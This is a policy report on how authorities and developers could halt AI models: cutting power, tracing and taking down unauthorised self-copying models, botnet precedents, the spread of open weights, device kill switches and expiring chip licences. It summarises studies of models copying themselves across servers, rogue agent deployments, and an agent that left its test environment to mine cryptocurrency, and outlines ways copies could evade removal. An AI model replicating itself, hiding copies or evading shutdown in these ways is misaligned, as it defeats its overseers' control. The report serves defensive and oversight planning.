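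Regulators are trying to stop data centres from disconnecting from the grid so easily. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has told NERC to submit the first mandatory standards by the end of 2026, and PJM expects rules in 2027 on staying connected during voltage dips. Texas has approved its own standards, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. These rules should reduce accidental disconnections, which would make a deliberate cut in one place less likely to push other sites onto their generators.

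Restoring power needs as much care as cutting it. NERC warns that large sites can cause trouble if they all reconnect without coordination, because grid operators have to raise generation as quickly as demand returns. Restoring power in stages also gives engineers time to check each hall before its servers start.

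## Finding and stopping unauthorised copies on other people's machines

Cutting a site's power or cables helps only if somebody knows the model is there. The developer may not know where a stolen or self-copied model is running, or even that it exists. In July, OpenAI could stop its agents while they were acting on other companies' machines because they relied on models in OpenAI's systems. An unauthorised copy has its own weights, so switching off the developer's systems doesn't stop it.

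### What a copy needs

To stay useful to whoever controls it, an unauthorised copy needs the complete weights, enough accelerators, money to pay for them or stolen access to them, and a network link. Defenders can detect or withhold something for each of these needs.

| Need | What defenders can see | What they can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Complete weights | A transfer of tens or hundreds of gigabytes | Fast connections out of the storage that holds the file |
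| Enough accelerators | Heavy use of machines that should be idle | Large rentals to customers nobody has checked |
| Money or stolen access | Unexpected bills, failed payments, strange logins | The account, the payment or the password |
| A network link | Scanning, and traffic with unfamiliar addresses | The connection |

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists large file transfers, unusual accelerator use, new model-serving programs and network scanning as signs of a copy, but notes that large transfers and new model servers are routine at companies that work with AI. A hospital whose server suddenly received 119 GB, the size of the weights in the paper's largest test, would have a much clearer warning than a company that rents out GPUs.

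Hardware also costs money. Air and colleagues put the rent of two H100s, an older NVIDIA accelerator, at $5 to $8 an hour, or $44,000 to $70,000 a year. Two H100s are enough to run one copy of a 122-billion-parameter model. If the payment fails or turns out to be fraudulent, the provider can close the account. Running a copy on a hijacked server avoids the rent, but the server's owner may notice the load or the bill.

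Cloud companies already deal with criminals who hijack accounts to mine cryptocurrency, which, like running AI, takes a lot of computing. Google reported in 2021 that 86% of 50 recently compromised machines on its cloud were mining cryptocurrency. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, researchers linked to Alibaba said in December 2025 that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Alerts from the company's firewall revealed the activity.

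An organisation that runs agents can make it harder for escaped copies to keep running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests capping agents' resources, the number of copies and their total spending. These caps apply only to accounts the organisation controls, so they have to be in place before a copy escapes.

### How long the weights take to move

Moving 1,000 GB of weights over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second takes at least 800 seconds, because 1,000 GB is 8,000 gigabits.

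| Link speed | 1,000 GB | 119 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 95 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2 h 13 min | 16 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2 h 39 min |

The targets that OpenAI set after the July incident allow about an hour between concerning activity and a pause. In that hour, a 10-gigabit link could carry 1,000 GB of weights four times, while a 100-megabit link could carry less than 5% of them. People could interrupt the slower transfer, but only an automatic block would stop the faster one in time.

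A developer can slow the theft of a model by limiting how fast data may leave the systems that hold its weights, as Anthropic began doing in 2025. Suppose the weights take up about 1 TB and an alarm sounds once 10 GB has left. At 10 gigabits a second, the alarm sounds after eight seconds and staff have 13 minutes before the copy is complete. At 100 megabits a second, it sounds after 13 minutes and they have about 22 hours. If they cut the connection before then, the thief has an incomplete file that won't run.

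The limit protects only the original, because a complete copy outside can move between other people's servers as fast as their links allow. In the tests by Air and colleagues, each new copy took 30 to 60 minutes, including setup. If every copy made another each hour, one would become 1,024 in ten hours, and at two H100s per copy they would occupy 2,048 H100s. Real growth would be far slower, because most attempts would fail and few servers within reach have the hardware. Still, a response that takes days has to deal with copies on more than one machine.

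### Taking a copy down

The first clue is likely to be a symptom, such as an attack coming from an unfamiliar address or a customer's huge bill. The responders then work through these steps:

1. Identify the host. Public registries show which company is responsible for an internet address. That company's own records show which customer was using it.
2. Contact the cloud or network provider, by phone if the copy is active. The provider can disconnect the machine at once without erasing anything.
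3. Preserve evidence. The provider copies the disk and saves the login, payment and traffic records, which it might otherwise delete on a schedule.
4. Suspend the account and end its machines. If the account belongs to a hijacked customer, the customer also has to replace its passwords and close the flaw before restarting anything.
5. Search for further copies. A large transfer out of the machine may lead to the next one, and other accounts may share its payment or contact details.
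6. Block re-registration. The provider refuses new accounts with the same details and warns other providers, which otherwise wouldn't recognise them.

If there are signs of several copies, responders have to decide when to carry out step 4. Closing one account right away stops one copy, but the others can replace it. Waiting until investigators have found more copies lets responders shut those copies down together, but the copies may multiply in the meantime. If making a new copy takes an hour, disconnecting each machine as soon as somebody finds it seems the better default.

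Ordinary abuse reports are too slow to stop unauthorised copies. AWS typically gives a customer 24 hours to answer an abuse notice before it may suspend the account. In 2019 abuse.ch, a Swiss project that collects reports of malicious websites, found that hosting companies took an average of eight and a half days to remove a reported site. The average was over a month on some Chinese networks. Those figures are old, and a call from a major AI developer would get more attention than a routine report about a website. Victims are also slow to notice intruders, and Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of ten days for organisations.

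Providers can act much faster when they are prepared. During a 2020 operation against a criminal network called TrickBot, Microsoft said it had disabled new servers less than three hours after finding them. One hosting company took less than six minutes after Microsoft notified it. An AI developer could get closer to those times by agreeing in advance with each provider on emergency contacts and the evidence the provider would want.

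Customer checks can let providers stop a copy before it starts. The big cloud providers generally ask for an email address, a phone number and a payment card. Most new accounts also can't use the most powerful accelerators until the customer requests access, and a person or program reviews the request. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) named identity checks as one of the remaining barriers to models that copy themselves. These checks are weaker against a human thief, who can appear in person or use an existing company.

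This procedure works only if the hosting provider cooperates. Some hosting companies attract customers by ignoring abuse reports, and a government that stole a model could run it in its own data centre. Outsiders might still cut some of that data centre's network links, but they could not suspend the account or check that the machines were off.

### Three botnets

Botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, offer the best measured record of removing unwanted software from other people's machines.

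| | Conficker | TrickBot | Emotet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | Several million at its peak in 2009 | More than 1 million from 2016 to 2020 | 1.6 million in the ten months before the takedown |
| Action | Defenders blocked the internet names it used to get updates | Microsoft and partners disabled its servers | Police took over its servers and removed the malware remotely |
| Share disabled | Most of the update channel, but no infected machines | 120 of 128 servers, or 94% | Practically all the servers |
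| What came back | Nearly 1 million machines still infected six years later | 140,000 new victims in about a year | 130,000 machines within four months of its return |

The Conficker malware spread through a flaw in Windows from late 2008. A group of companies and internet registries took control of the names that infected machines contacted for instructions. The blocking had gaps, and some machines received an update by another route in April 2009. The criminals eventually abandoned the network, but the malware stayed on the infected machines. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) compared 62 countries and found that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference. Infections disappeared more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP. Defenders could disable the network from outside, but they relied on millions of owners to remove the malware,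 and many owners never cleaned their machines.

In October 2020, Microsoft and its partners disabled 62 of the 69 TrickBot servers on Microsoft's initial list. TrickBot's operators added 59 more, and the partners disabled 58 of those. Most of the surviving servers were hijacked household devices, so there was no hosting company to ask to shut them down. The security company Check Point counted over 140,000 further victims in the year after the operation.

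Police in eight countries took over Emotet's servers in January 2021. They used the botnet's own update system to send infected machines a program that removed the malware on 25 April. This was the most thorough of these operations, yet Emotet returned in November through machines infected with TrickBot, another botnet that an earlier operation had failed to shut down completely. By March 2022 the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 machines infected with Emotet, or 8% of the earlier figure.

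### How a model differs from ordinary malware

Emotet's comeback would have been far harder for a large AI model. Ordinary malware usually takes up less than a megabyte and can run unnoticed on almost any PC. If each of the 130,000 machines had needed two H100s, Emotet's operators would have had to find 260,000 of them, enough to fill a data centre of several hundred megawatts. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle for a self-copying model outside the laboratory is finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs. Few servers on the public internet have such GPUs.

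In other respects a model would be harder to deal with than a botnet. Most botnets depend on orders from their operators, so an infected PC does little harm once defenders have taken the control servers, but a model that plans its own actions needs no orders. It also has no update system that police could take over to remove it. Disabling 94% of TrickBot's servers crippled a much larger number of PCs, at least for a while, but disabling 94% of a model's copies would stop only those copies.

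Patching also helps less against AI-driven worms. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with traditional worms such as WannaCry, which people can halt by fixing the particular flaws they use. An AI agent may find a different flaw on the next machine.

### From METR's analysis to the tests of 2026

People had the idea that a model might spread by itself before models could do it. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) called this ability autonomous replication and adaptation. A system had it to the extent that it could make money, buy computing power, install its own weights on new machines, and change its approach when something failed. It did not have to escape from its developer, because the weights might already be available to it.

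METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes a scenario in which a developer loses control of a capable model, and copies of it then acquire money and hardware and avoid shutdown. METR found no decisive barrier to this. It calculated that the copies would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the money that criminals make from business email fraud. They might struggle to buy data-centre accelerators in bulk, but they could use gaming cards, which made up about 10% of the world's capacity for inference. METR thought that authorities would have difficulty shutting down copies spread over many hidden sites.

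This argument concerned future models, and METR did not prioritise the scenario. For the purpose of a halt, its weakest step is the one from having money to keeping a large amount of hardware running unnoticed. The next tests dealt mostly with copying.

In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven frontier models on separate parts of the task of copying themselves onto other machines. The best were good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a provider's website. They were much worse at setting up copies on that hardware and keeping access to it, and none of the seven could yet do every part.

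Models improved quickly after that. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research reported that a 27-billion-parameter open model had copied itself across four servers on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single instruction. They also measured how often Claude models could set up a copy of another company's open model on a first target. Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the attempts it didn't refuse, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%.

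The researchers had told the models to copy themselves and named the targets, which had deliberate flaws and none of the usual defences. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that the test resembled ordinary automated hacking more than "machine life". That seems right, but removing the copies would take a company the same work either way.

Between February and March 2026, METR studied whether the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that small rogue deployments were plausible but that the agents could not make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation,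 or kept one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down.

This is the most relevant assessment of whether current models could sustain themselves, but it concerns AI companies' own systems, where security staff can search every machine. The owner of a hijacked server elsewhere may not be looking. The assessment is also nine months old, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Participants could leave the study without any announcement, although these four stayed.

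Models have now done much of the copying that AISI found difficult for them in 2025, but there is less evidence that they can stay running afterwards. No published test appears to have required a model to pay for its hardware, or hold on to stolen hardware, for weeks while somebody tried to remove the model.

### Hard to remove or easy to find?

Some researchers expect such copies to become almost impossible to remove. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that shutting down servers will stop working once an AI can copy itself reliably. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that no single party has the authority to enforce a shutdown across everyone's systems. In his newsletter, Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that he expects some self-copying agents to find lasting niches on the internet, and suggests that people may have to release defensive agents to hunt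 them. In the research he was discussing, full attacks succeeded about 37% of the time overall.

Others think copies can be found through the hardware they need. Watkins said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly copy itself at present because of the resources required. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill most of the memory of two eight-accelerator B200 servers. The companies that own such servers know where they are and bill someone for their use, so a search for copies of a frontier model can start with a limited number of owners.

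The disagreement therefore depends on how small a model can be and still replicate itself from start to finish. In a study for Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tried to estimate this size. They found that models with up to 30 billion parameters can complete many of the steps but make mistakes when they combine them. The much larger GLM-5.2 completed the full cycle, reaching all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and warn that a self-replicating system of this kind would have no central point to shut off.

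They also ran a 26-billion-parameter model on 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). At that speed, the boxes would need a month to generate a million tokens, which a long agent task can use. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double only every few days. If it doubled every three days, one group of boxes would become about 1,000 groups in a month, so defenders would have weeks to respond. But they would be asking the owners of cheap household devices to act, and Conficker's clean-up failed even though the owners sat in front of the infected machines.

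The hardware argument is much stronger than the other one for today's frontier models. It weakens as smaller models become able to do the same work, although a copy running on a few TV boxes would be too slow to do much harm quickly.

Critics doubt that the experiments support even the warning about small models. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents and told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that the missing login makes their result an upper limit. The simulated devices were also too small to run the model that directed the copying. That model ran on a separate server, and switching off that server would have stopped the spread.

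## Open-weight models and personal devices

Unlike someone who has stolen a model, a person who runs an open-weight model usually has no need to hide it, because the developer released it for anyone to copy. To shut down all the copies, a government would have to persuade or force a very large number of ordinary owners to switch off models they hold legally.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

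In April 2024 a Microsoft team published the weights of a model called WizardLM-2, realised it had skipped a required test for toxic output, and took the files down within about a day. Microsoft couldn't delete the copies that users had already downloaded, and users uploaded them again.

Meta had a similar experience in 2023 with LLaMA, whose weights it gave only to approved researchers. About a week after the release, somebody shared the weights through BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer system. BitTorrent cuts a file into pieces, and everyone who downloads a piece can send it to others. No central server holds the file, and it stays available as long as the people online together have every piece.

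Today's models are much bigger, but their files still fit on a disk. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that the weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 TB, so a 2 TB external drive can hold them. At least one other Hugging Face user keeps a full copy in a separate account. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* offers versions that volunteers have compressed, one of them to between one and two bits per parameter. At that rate the weights take up between 350 and 700 GB. Other people fine-tune models, training them further on a small set of examples. A search for the original file's hash misses both the compressed and the fine-tuned versions.

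A developer's last good chance to stop an open-weight model is before it publishes the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, sold access to GLM-5.3 for two weeks before posting its weights on 28 August, according to Spheron's *GLM-5.3 GPU Cloud* (2026). Until it released the weights, each company could have switched off its model like any closed one.

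### How far GLM-5.2 has spread

GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face's staff used to investigate the July break-in, shows how quickly copies spread. Z.ai released it on 16 June. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) counted 513,000 downloads of GLM-5.2 in the model's first month.

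Other companies soon offered GLM-5.2 too. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* is a catalogue page with a copy of the weights, and Featherless sells access to a running version through *zai-org/GLM-5.2* (2026). The model's MIT licence lets anyone use, change and resell it without telling Z.ai, so Z.ai has no complete list of companies to contact about switching it off.

GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters. At half a byte each, the weights take about 377 GB, so four B200 accelerators can hold a copy with room to spare. A workstation with 512 GB of ordinary memory could probably run the model slowly.

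Download counts are a poor measure of how many copies exist. A server that fetches the file each time it restarts can add ten downloads in a day, while a company may download a model once and run it on a hundred servers. The count also covers only the developer's own page. For Ornith, a smaller coding model, Hugging Face recorded 1.14 million downloads of the original and 1.79 million of an official compressed version.

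Counts of derivatives, the models that people build from an existing one, also vary. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, on its own site. Alibaba's count is more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). Users were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day to Hugging Face, so they would have added about 3,500 in the 18 days that Fable 5 was off.

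### Hosting companies and private machines

No published survey appears to measure how much open-weight models are used through a few hosting companies and how much on private machines. Each available figure covers only one or the other.

Most downloads are of small models. theCUBE Research reports that models with more than 100 billion parameters account for only about 1% of downloads on Hugging Face, and that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2%. But one download of a large model may serve a million customers, so large models could account for a large share of actual use.

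Data on requests has the opposite bias. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which follows about 1,500 open models, uses figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many hosting companies. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* objects that such data leaves out everyone who runs a model on their own hardware, so small models, which run on gaming cards or even ordinary processors, barely appear in the data.

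It seems safe to infer that large models run mostly in data centres, because few people own four Nvidia B200 GPUs, and that small models run mostly on private machines. The ranking below is based on this inference, so it gives an order but no percentages.

| Measure | Use of a large model it would reach | Use of a small model it would reach | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting companies stop selling access | Probably most | Little | Customers move to a host abroad |
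| Clouds ban the model on rented machines | Much of the rest | Some | Customers don't say what they run |
| Governments press large organisations that own servers | Some | Little | Nobody knows who uses it |
| Download sites delete the files | Very little at first | Very little at first | Users upload them again |
| Police seize machines | Almost none | Almost none | There are too many machines |

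Officials would contact hosting companies first because they are few and easy to find. OpenRouter listed seven providers of Kimi K3 when Moonshot released the weights, and an official could phone all seven in an afternoon. Moonshot also has some leverage over the larger ones, because its licence requires any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. That agreement could require the company to stop serving the model on request. GLM-5.2's licence gives Z.ai no such leverage. Hosts outside the US could ignore a US order, and so could Z.ai and Moonshot.

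Cloud companies could ban a model in their terms of service, but a customer who rents a bare server can load whatever software they like. To enforce the ban, the company would have to inspect customers' disks or look for the model's pattern of activity, and fine-tuned versions would be hard to tell apart from permitted models.

Large organisations would mostly obey a legal order to stop using a model if they knew they were using it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the US economy and that much of the use is hard to track. The committee compares them to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. Congress's intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay billions to remove it. Engineers could find a radio mast and confirm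 that it was gone, but a model may be one component of a product with a different name, so the buyer may not know it is there.

Deleting a model's files from download sites stops hardly any running copies. The exceptions are instances that download the weights again whenever they restart. Deletion also makes the model harder for new users to find. It would work best in the first hours after a release.

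Seizure is permanent but very slow. If only one in a hundred of GLM-5.2's first-month downloads led to a working copy, there would be about 5,000 copies. Police raiding 20 sites a day would need more than eight months to reach them all, which would give owners plenty of time to duplicate the files.

So far the US government has used few of these measures. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Hosting companies look like the best chokepoint for large models, but there is no equivalent for small ones.

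### Home computers that share one model

Several home computers can also work together to run a model too large for any one of them to hold. Petals, a research system from 2022, splits a large model into blocks of layers. Each volunteer's computer holds a few blocks, and a request passes from machine to machine until it has gone through every block. Petals ran a 176-billion-parameter model at about one token a second.

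A pool like this can survive the loss of many members. Suppose a model has 20 blocks, each held by five of 100 computers. If half of the computers disconnect at random, the chance that a particular block loses all five is about 1 in 32, and the chance that every block survives is about 53%. If 80% disconnect, the chance that the model still works falls below 1 in 2,000. Someone who knew which computers held which blocks could break the pool by switching off the five that held one block, though the remaining members could repair it if they could download that block again.

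So a pooled copy is easier to stop than 100 separate copies. It is also slow, because the partial results have to travel over home internet connections, and the delay limits what an agent could do with it.

### Phones, laptops and offline computers

Many personal devices have a remote switch. The maker or an employer controls it, and it works only when the device is online.

| Device | Who can disable a model on it | When the model stops | What escapes |
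|---|---|---|---|
| Phone with a built-in model | The maker, through an update | When the phone next connects and installs it | Phones that stay offline or refuse updates |
| Company laptop | The employer's IT staff | Minutes to hours, if it is online | Laptops nobody has switched on |
| Offline computer | Whoever can reach it | When somebody visits | Any machine nobody knows about |
| Robot or vehicle | The operator, if it has a signal | After it reaches a safe state | Machines out of range |

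These switches work best on models that the maker supplied. Google's Chrome browser, for example, downloads a small model called Gemini Nano to many computers and deletes it if disk space runs low or a company's policy turns the feature off. The same mechanism could remove the model everywhere, but it wouldn't affect an open-weight model that the owner had downloaded in a separate program. A phone's maker could block that program, but the owner of a home computer can normally install another.

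Samsung's effort to disable the Galaxy Note 7 is the best-documented attempt to disable a consumer device remotely. Samsung recalled the phone in 2016 after batteries caught fire. By December, owners in the United States had returned about 93% of the phones, and Samsung announced an update that would stop the rest from charging. Verizon, a large phone network, at first refused to distribute the update because it didn't want to leave customers without a phone in an emergency. It later agreed, but in mid-January thousands of its customers were still using the phone, and Verizon planned to redirect their non-emergency calls to customer service.

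Samsung said later that month that owners had returned about 96% of the roughly 3 million phones sold worldwide, which leaves around 120,000. Some of those were probably dead or forgotten, and nobody has published how many the update disabled. Samsung had offered refunds, and owners knew that the phone might catch fire. People asked to give up a useful AI model would have much less reason to cooperate.

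AI is easier to halt on company laptops, because the user doesn't own the machine. A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike in July 2024 suggests how fast a halt could be. CrowdStrike sent it out at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Computers that were offline for the whole period were unaffected. A halt would need far less control over the machine, since IT staff could delete one program and leave the laptop working.

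For computers that stay offline, a developer could build a program that stops unless it receives fresh permission every week. That works for a closed model as long as the computer's owner can't alter the program. With open weights, the owner can run the model with different software. A similar timer inside the chip would be harder to remove.

### Machines that have to stop safely

A remote lock can work on heavy machinery even after an enemy has seized it. In 2022 Russian soldiers took 27 pieces of John Deere farm equipment, including tractors and harvesters, from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine. Some of it turned up in Chechnya, more than 1,000 km away by road, but the dealer had locked it remotely and the thieves couldn't use it. A source told CNN that they were looking for someone to bypass the lock.

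Those machines were presumably parked or easy to stop. A delivery drone in the air or a car on a motorway can't safely lose the model that steers it. Engineers design such machines to reach a safe state first, for instance by landing or pulling over. A halt then means refusing new jobs, bringing each machine to its safe state, confirming that it has stopped moving and only then shutting down the model.

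Pulling over can itself be dangerous. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over, which was its standard safe response. It would have done less harm if it had stayed where it was.

Stopping a whole fleet at once can also overwhelm the remote staff who support it. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's robotaxis sent requests to the company's remote staff to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and cars waiting for a reply blocked junctions. An operator that halted thousands of cars in the same minute could expect a similar queue. It would do better to halt them in groups, and to leave the driving model running if the dangerous model is a different one.

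### How far open models are behind

If people can stop closed models but not open ones, the value of a halt depends partly on how soon open models can do the same things. Several groups measured this in 2026, using different tests.

| Comparison | Gap | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Best open and closed models, general ability | 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Best open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
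| GLM-5.2 and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI, 2026 |
| Models on one gaming card and the frontier | 6 to 12 months | Epoch AI, August 2025 |

The first figure comes from Edwards and Emberson (2026), *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, which used an index combining many benchmarks. The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The four-month lag was up slightly from three months in October 2025. They note that the gap would be larger if they could include unreleased closed models.

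Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. AISI found a slightly smaller gap for the older GLM-5.2, and says the gap was previously six to ten months. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models*, compared public benchmarks with private ones that developers can't prepare for. It found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months would really be nearly eight.

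Epoch AI has not listed a newer estimate for consumer hardware, so the last row is more than a year old. Epoch based that estimate on an RTX 5090, a gaming card that then cost less than $2,500, and warned that developers of small models often tune them for particular benchmarks. Compression has improved since. Prism ML's Bonsai-27B, released in July 2026, fits 27 billion parameters into 3.9 GB and runs on a laptop. Hugging Face reports that it keeps about 90% of the uncompressed model's benchmark scores.

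### What a halt of closed models would gain

The lag starts when an ability first appears, so a halt leaves less time than the table suggests. Suppose a government stops all closed models because of a hacking ability that appeared two months earlier. With a lag of six to seven months, open models would have the same ability four to five months after the halt. Within perhaps another year, a model with that ability might run on one gaming card.

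Open-weight models already have some worrying abilities. Epoch researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Halting closed models wouldn't take that ability away from anyone.

These estimates assume that open developers carry on at the same pace. The House committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. One way to extract them is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. If the committee is right, a halt would cut off that supply and open models would improve more slowly too. But a developer with a strong model and plenty of accelerators can still improve it by other means. If closed development stopped for a year, open models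 would very likely catch up.

If the danger comes from a fault in one closed model, as it did with OpenAI's internal model in July, stopping that model removes the danger permanently. Open models with the same general ability don't necessarily share the fault. The four-month lag matters when the danger comes from the ability itself.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

China has already tried to suppress one kind of distributed computing, Bitcoin mining, nationwide. Miners use specialised chips to compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner earns new coins. In May 2021 the central government announced a crackdown, and over the next few weeks provinces ordered mining farms to close and cut off their electricity.

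The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated miners' locations from the internet addresses they used to connect to mining pools. China's share of the world's mining power was about 75% in September 2019, still 46% in April 2021, and zero in July 2021. Worldwide, mining power fell by more than half between mid-May and early July that year.

Neither result lasted. Miners shipped their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere, and the world total was back at its old level by December, about five months after its lowest point. China's measured share returned to 22% in September and was 21% in January 2022. The Cambridge researchers thought it unlikely that so much equipment had come back within a month, and more likely that some miners had never stopped and had hidden behind foreign internet addresses until they felt safer. In October 2025, the industry tracker Hashrate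 Index still put China's share at 14%.

Cryptocurrency mining and AI are comparable in several ways. Both use a lot of electricity and run on machines that people can move. An AI server's power use doesn't make it much harder to hide than a mining machine. A common mining machine of 2021 drew about 3.25 kW, and a server with eight B200 chips draws about 14 kW. A hidden site with enough electricity for 100 mining machines could therefore run about 20 such servers, each holding a copy of a large model.

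Cryptocurrency mining machines cost a few thousand dollars each, while a server with eight B200 GPUs costs hundreds of thousands and comes from very few suppliers. That makes large models easier to suppress than mining. Small models are harder to suppress because they run on gaming cards that millions of people own for other reasons.

China also acted alone, which left miners with plenty of legal places to go. A halt that most large countries joined would leave far fewer. Bitcoin's puzzle also automatically gets easier when miners leave, so those who kept mining earned more coins for the same electricity, which gave them an extra reason to continue. People running a banned model would gain similarly only if customers paid more for scarce access.

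By January 2022, China's ban on bitcoin mining had cut the country's share of mining by more than half. That is a decent result for a government worried about electricity use, but in an AI halt, every hidden server would still have the complete weights. The authorities would also find it harder to tell how many servers were left. Anyone can estimate the total computing power of bitcoin mining from how fast miners solve the puzzle, but AI inference leaves no such public record.

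## Controls built into AI chips

A hidden server still depends on its accelerators. If those chips needed regular permission to run, the authorities could stop the server without finding it. Researchers call controls like this hardware-enabled mechanisms. These mechanisms are part of a chip or its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and either report how people use the chip or limit what it can do.

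Aarne, Fist and Withers made an influential early case for building controls into AI chips in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They mainly wanted better ways to enforce export controls and any future rules on AI. They argued that much of the necessary technology was already in everyday use, for example in the security features that keep unapproved apps off iPhones. Some of the mechanisms researchers have since proposed could stop a running model, while others only help locate the chip.

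### A licence that runs out

The most direct way to build a halt into a chip is to make it need a licence that expires. This would work as follows:

1. The maker builds a public key into every chip. A licensing body holds the matching private key and signs licences with it.
2. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the licensing body along with its own identity.
3. The licensing body looks up the chip in its records. If it finds no problem, it signs a licence that contains the random number and lasts, say, 30 days.
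4. The chip checks the signature and runs normally until the licence expires. The random number prevents the owner from using an old licence again.
5. If no new licence arrives in time, the chip stops or slows down.

The licensing body halts the chips by refusing to renew their licences. It doesn't have to send them a command, so an owner can't keep them running by unplugging the network cable.

Suppose 10,000 chips have 30-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates, and each chip renews on its last day. If the licensing body refuses every renewal from today, about 333 chips stop each day. All of them stop within 30 days, after running for about 15 more days on average. Chips that renew early run for longer after the refusals begin. If they always renew with 10 days left, they have between 10 and 30 days remaining, or 20 on average.

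A copy of a large model split across eight chips would fail sooner, because it stops when the first chip does. If the eight licences expire on random dates, that happens after 3.3 days on average. But the orchestrator can build new copies from chips that still have licences, so a determined operator could keep some copies running until almost all the licences have expired.

Thirty-day licences expire far too slowly for an emergency. With one-hour licences, every chip would stop within an hour of renewals ending. Ten million chips would send about 2,800 renewal requests a second, which a large web service could handle. But if the licensing service failed for 14½ hours, as AWS did in October 2025, every chip with a one-hour licence would stop. Chips with 30-day licences that renew 10 days early would keep running.

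Slowing a chip is less drastic than stopping it, but it leaves the model running. At 1% of its normal speed, a model that produces 50 tokens a second would produce one every two seconds. That is slightly faster than the Android TV boxes ran in Zhou and Freeman's test.

A licence also covers everything the chip does. If a hospital's software shares the server with a dangerous model, both stop.

### Chips that report what and where they are

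Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it runs. NVIDIA offers it in Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data centres. The owner installs a small program on each server to collect measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings. The GPU signs them with a key that NVIDIA can trace to its own records. NVIDIA's servers compare the measurements with the expected values and return a pass or a fail. NVIDIA runs the check daily or on demand.

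Passing an attestation check shows that a chip is genuine and its configuration is intact, but not which model it is running. The monitoring program can only read data, so it can't stop anything. Attestation could still help keep a model off. A developer can encrypt the model's weights and give the key only to chips that pass attestation. If the developer stops giving out the key, servers can't load the encrypted file again, but instances that already have the decrypted weights in memory keep running.

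Attestation also makes it possible to check a chip's location remotely. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a signed proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judged this kind of method the most promising.

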